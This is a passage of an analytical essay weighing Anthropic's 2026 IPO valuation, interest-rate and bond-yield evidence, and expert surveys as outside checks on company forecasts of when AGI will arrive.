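Market prices and expert surveys offer an outside check on company forecasts, such as Amodei's hunch that a "country of geniuses" was as likely as not within one to three years. Investors lose money if they are wrong, but prices also reflect much besides their views on AGI. Surveyed experts can give a date for AGI directly, but they face no penalty for getting it wrong.

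### Anthropic sells shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, a Reuters report, notes that the company had first suggested a price of $70 to $78 and then also increased the number of shares on offer by about 19%. Extra shares sold through the banks later brought the total to about $93.5 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026).

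Investors had been lowering their estimates for weeks before that. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers in early October thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. After the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, investors began discussing $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion, with some considering $1.1 trillion. They were reacting to the company's accounts and the general mood of the market, as they would with any large company.

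Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that major American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because investors were worried about AI. Anthropic was trading below $83 by 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day. It then rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

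Newspapers have valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, all at the same share price of $83. The lowest figure includes only the roughly 13.3 billion shares that already exist. The highest is "fully diluted", which means it also includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' stock options and restricted stock, for a total of about 18.1 billion. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) gives the $1.4 trillion figure, which implies almost 17 billion shares, so it probably includes only some of the promised shares. The diluted count is more useful to anyone who plans to hold the stock for years, because future profits will be divided among all those shares.

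### What $1.5 trillion requires

For an investor to earn 10% a year for five years, a company worth $1.5 trillion today has to be worth about $2.4 trillion in 2031. If buyers in 2031 will pay 25 times a year's profit, Anthropic needs an annual profit of about $97 billion by then, ignoring dividends and any further share issues.

The table applies the same sum to other prices since the listing.

| When | Share price | Value, existing shares | Value, fully diluted | Yearly profit needed by 2031 |
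|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $1.1tn | $1.5tn | $97bn |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.5tn | $2.0tn | $130bn |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.3tn | $1.8tn | $113bn |
| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $1.0tn | $1.3tn | $86bn |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $1.6tn | $2.2tn | $141bn |

The result depends heavily on the multiple. The $97 billion rises to $161 billion if buyers in 2031 pay only 15 times profit, and falls to $60 billion if they pay 40 times.

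Companies have made profits of $97 billion or more without AGI. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, and Microsoft earned about $102 billion in the year to June 2025. If Anthropic kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need about $320 billion in revenue to earn $97 billion. Its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, so revenue would have to grow by about 32% a year. It grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so the 30% margin is more doubtful than the revenue growth. An investor who thinks AGI is a fantasy could still pay $83 a share if they expected Anthropic to become a very profitable software company, so the price doesn't prove that investors expect AGI.

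The price does limit how much buyers can expect from AGI. Suppose AGI would bring Anthropic $1 trillion of profit a year by 2031, which is 2% of the world's wages on Patel's figure. At the same return and multiple, the company would be worth $15.5 trillion today if that profit were certain. Buyers who valued it at $1.5 trillion can't have put the chance of that profit above 10%, even if they thought Anthropic would otherwise be worthless. Someone who put the chance at 50% should have been willing to pay five times the offer price.

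But those buyers may have thought AGI likely and doubted that Anthropic would keep much of the gain. A 50% chance of $193 billion a year justifies the same price as a 10% chance of almost $1 trillion. The share price reflects the odds of AGI multiplied by the part of its value the company could keep, and we can't work out either one from the price alone.

### Why investors bought

Few of the buyers have said anything about AGI. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, a fund manager that put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, told Reuters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". He thought Anthropic arguably had the best chance of staying there. He is betting that leading companies will keep their profits, and that bet would pay off even if AI became very good at office work and then stopped improving.

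Other investors had a less developed case for buying. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX said some of the demand might come from investors "not wanting to miss out" on a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Index funds buy whatever their index contains, so their purchases don't reflect a view of a company's prospects. The analytics firm Intropic expected them to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

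Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them make chips or rent out computing power, so they gain when Anthropic has money to spend. According to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026), Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of the stock at the offer price. Such a supplier might invest even if it thought the shares were somewhat overpriced.

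The sceptics also raise ordinary business concerns. Bill Gunderson, an investment adviser quoted by Khaleej Times, called Anthropic "a one-trick pony" that has to make a profit soon.

Between 25 November and 3 December the shares rose by 65% from their lowest price to their highest. Investors' view of AGI probably didn't change that much in eight days. On 30 November, the day of the model delay, the shares closed 15.9% higher. Besides the news about cryptography, *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, lists rumours of strong November sales and the stock's entry into the MSCI indexes that evening as possible causes. AI shares in general had also fallen when Jensen Huang abruptly left Nvidia, and recovered when the board reinstated him.

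### Why a share price cannot register extinction

Investors can't profit from correctly predicting human extinction. If Anthropic's AI killed everyone, an investor who had bet against its shares would not live to collect the winnings, and one who had moved the money into Microsoft shares or government bonds would lose everything too. Fear of extinction therefore gives investors no reason to prefer one company's shares to another's.

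The risk of extinction could still lower the price of all shares, since a payment is worth less if the owner may be dead when it arrives. The effect is small at the odds most people discuss. A 1% chance of extinction each year cuts the value of a payment due in five years by about 5%, and Anthropic's share price often moves by more than that in a day. News that AI is improving faster may also raise both hopes of profit and fears of disaster, so the price could rise while investors were becoming more frightened. Share prices don't fully reflect lesser catastrophes either, because limited liability means that people who own no shares bear most of the damage.

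### What interest rates should show

Interest rates avoid part of this problem, because in the standard theory expecting either great wealth or extinction pushes them up. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) made this argument in *AGI and the EMH*, an essay that became well known among AI forecasters. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save today. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher rates, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise in either case.

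In its simplest form, the theory gives the real interest rate as

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is the yearly growth of consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ is the measure of risk aversion that Jones used. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction is 10%, the rate is 13%.

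In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define a good outcome as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the normal pace, and a bad one as AI that causes extinction. Using inflation-protected bonds from four countries and forecasters' inflation expectations from 89, they also find that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

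Rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Halperin still held the first view on 31 March 2026, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He thought market prices implied no explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps 20. He didn't think anyone could infer a smaller change, such as growth of 5% a year, from interest rates.

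That rate is consistent with a modest chance of something extreme. Suppose lenders would accept 2% (an invented figure) in a world without AGI, and that money will be worthless after AGI because everyone will either be dead or have all they want. The table shows the rate lenders would ask for.

| Chance that money is worthless when the loan falls due | 10-year loan | 30-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
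| 20% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

A 30-year rate of 2.75% would thus be consistent with a 20% chance of utopia or extinction by 2056. The rate would be higher if lenders shared Amodei's hunch about the next few years and expected either result to follow. Other causes could also explain the whole difference between 2% and 2.75%. Halperin himself mentions central banks' fight against inflation and technology companies' huge borrowing to build data centres.

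Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth brings products that nobody can buy today, people may save to afford them later. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modelled the question twice and got opposite answers. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who expect AI push interest rates up. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

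### Bond yields when a new model comes out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how interest rates on American government bonds changed around each of 30 dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a new model. The July 2026 revision covers releases from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to December 2025.

Bond yields (the interest that bonds pay at their current price) fell on average after the releases, but they should have risen if investors had thought that each release brought explosive growth or extinction closer. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks, which is large given how many other events affect the market in that time. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so the drop wasn't only a change in expected inflation.

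With so few releases, the pattern could be luck. Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and counted how often yields moved as much as they did around the real releases. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after adjusting for the number of bonds tested, chance alone would produce such a result about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%, too high for most economists to rule out luck.

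They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The forecasters' median date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, where the odds of a fluke were under 1% in the shorter period and 4% in the longer one. Neither the S&P 500 index nor Nvidia's stock moved much more than usual around either group.

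The result holds when any single release date is left out, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out two or three dates can make it statistically insignificant. An earlier version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 working paper, covered only releases in 2023 and 2024 and found an effect in the same direction. The 2025 releases continued the pattern, which is some reassurance that the earlier finding wasn't a coincidence.

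In the standard theory, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of extinction or utopia. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have cut expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. They find these numbers surprisingly large and doubt the simple model behind them.

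Economists have proposed at least three other explanations, all of which allow investors to be optimistic about AI. In Maresca's 2026 model, the gains go to people who own shares, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes the rich richer and that the rich save much of what they gain, which pushes rates down. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in The Two Cents, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that growth makes the American government a safer borrower, because tax revenue rises with the economy while spending on pensions and health care depends mostly on the number of old people. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion.

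The last explanation has some evidence against it. If investors had come to think that the government was less likely to default, the price of insurance against a default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement. Their data can't distinguish between the other two explanations. Even so, some professional investors already accept the finding. PIMCO, one of the largest bond managers, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI could be good for bonds over the next several years.

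In a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren added open-weight models and found that long-term yields rise after their release and fall after the release of closed models. The total effect of AI on yields may therefore be smaller than the first study implies. Yields may respond differently to open models because free models spread the gains more widely. That would fit explanations based on who gets rich, but nobody has shown this.

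Bond investors seem to treat a new model as news about the whole economy, not only about technology companies. Their reaction doesn't reveal what odds they give AGI, and it is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for people who have just started to expect utopia or extinction sooner.

### What experts expect

The March 2025 survey that the AI Now Institute cited against the companies came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of the 475 respondents, who were mostly from universities, called "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. They were judging a method, so a researcher who expected AGI in 2030 through some new technique would have been counted among the 76%. Companies are looking for new techniques as well as building bigger data centres.

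AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish at AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Chow and colleagues, the median answer was 2061 in the first survey, of 352 researchers, and 2059 six years later, in the 2022 survey of 738. In late 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the median answer from 2,778 researchers was 2047, 12 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

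Wording changes these answers a lot. In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the researchers' two answers can't both be right. Most people invited to these surveys didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually hopeful or worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a more careful survey of an expert panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. If it did arrive, the experts' median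 date was 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave a median date of 2047, also assuming that such AI arrives.

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026 their median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, even though the system must pass a tough version of the Turing test, answer difficult questions and show skill at robotics. Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who already find AI exciting are more likely to join.

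| When they answered | Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | When machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | The same | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| By March 2025 | 475 AAAI respondents | Whether scaling current approaches will yield AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | When AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
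| July 2026 | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | When the first general AI system appears | October 2032 |

Experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

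That is a good reason to move the experts' dates closer, but not to replace them with the companies' dates. Unlike most jobs, an olympiad has fixed questions and agreed answers, so an expert whose forecast for the contest was five years too late might be more or less wrong about AGI.

The date of success matters as much to a company as the odds. In the earlier break-even example, an attempt costs $100 billion and success is worth $500 billion. If the $500 billion arrives in 2032, it is worth about $282 billion now to investors who want 10% a year, and the company breaks even at a 35% chance of success. If it arrives in 2050, it is worth only $51 billion now. The attempt would then lose money even if success were certain, unless products sold along the way paid for about half of it. A company that accepted the Forecasting Research Institute's median could still justify building AI, but mainly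 for what it could sell before AGI.

### Nobody has asked the staff

These surveys cover when or how AGI will arrive. Nobody seems to have published a survey of why staff at the frontier developers want to build it. AI Impacts has certainly reached some of them, because they publish at the same conferences as its other respondents, but people with different motives, such as curing cancer or retiring early, could give the same forecast.

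Such a survey would cost little compared with the industry's other spending. Outsiders would have to run it and keep the answers anonymous, since many employees own shares whose price depends partly on what people believe about the company. The outsiders could ask employees whether they would take the same job for half the pay, whether they would support a verified pause that included every rival, and what they think their colleagues would say. The last question is useful because people are often more candid about others than about themselves. For now, the evidence about employees' motives consists of open letters, resignations and the impressions of people like Hinton and Coxon, who knew only some of their colleagues.
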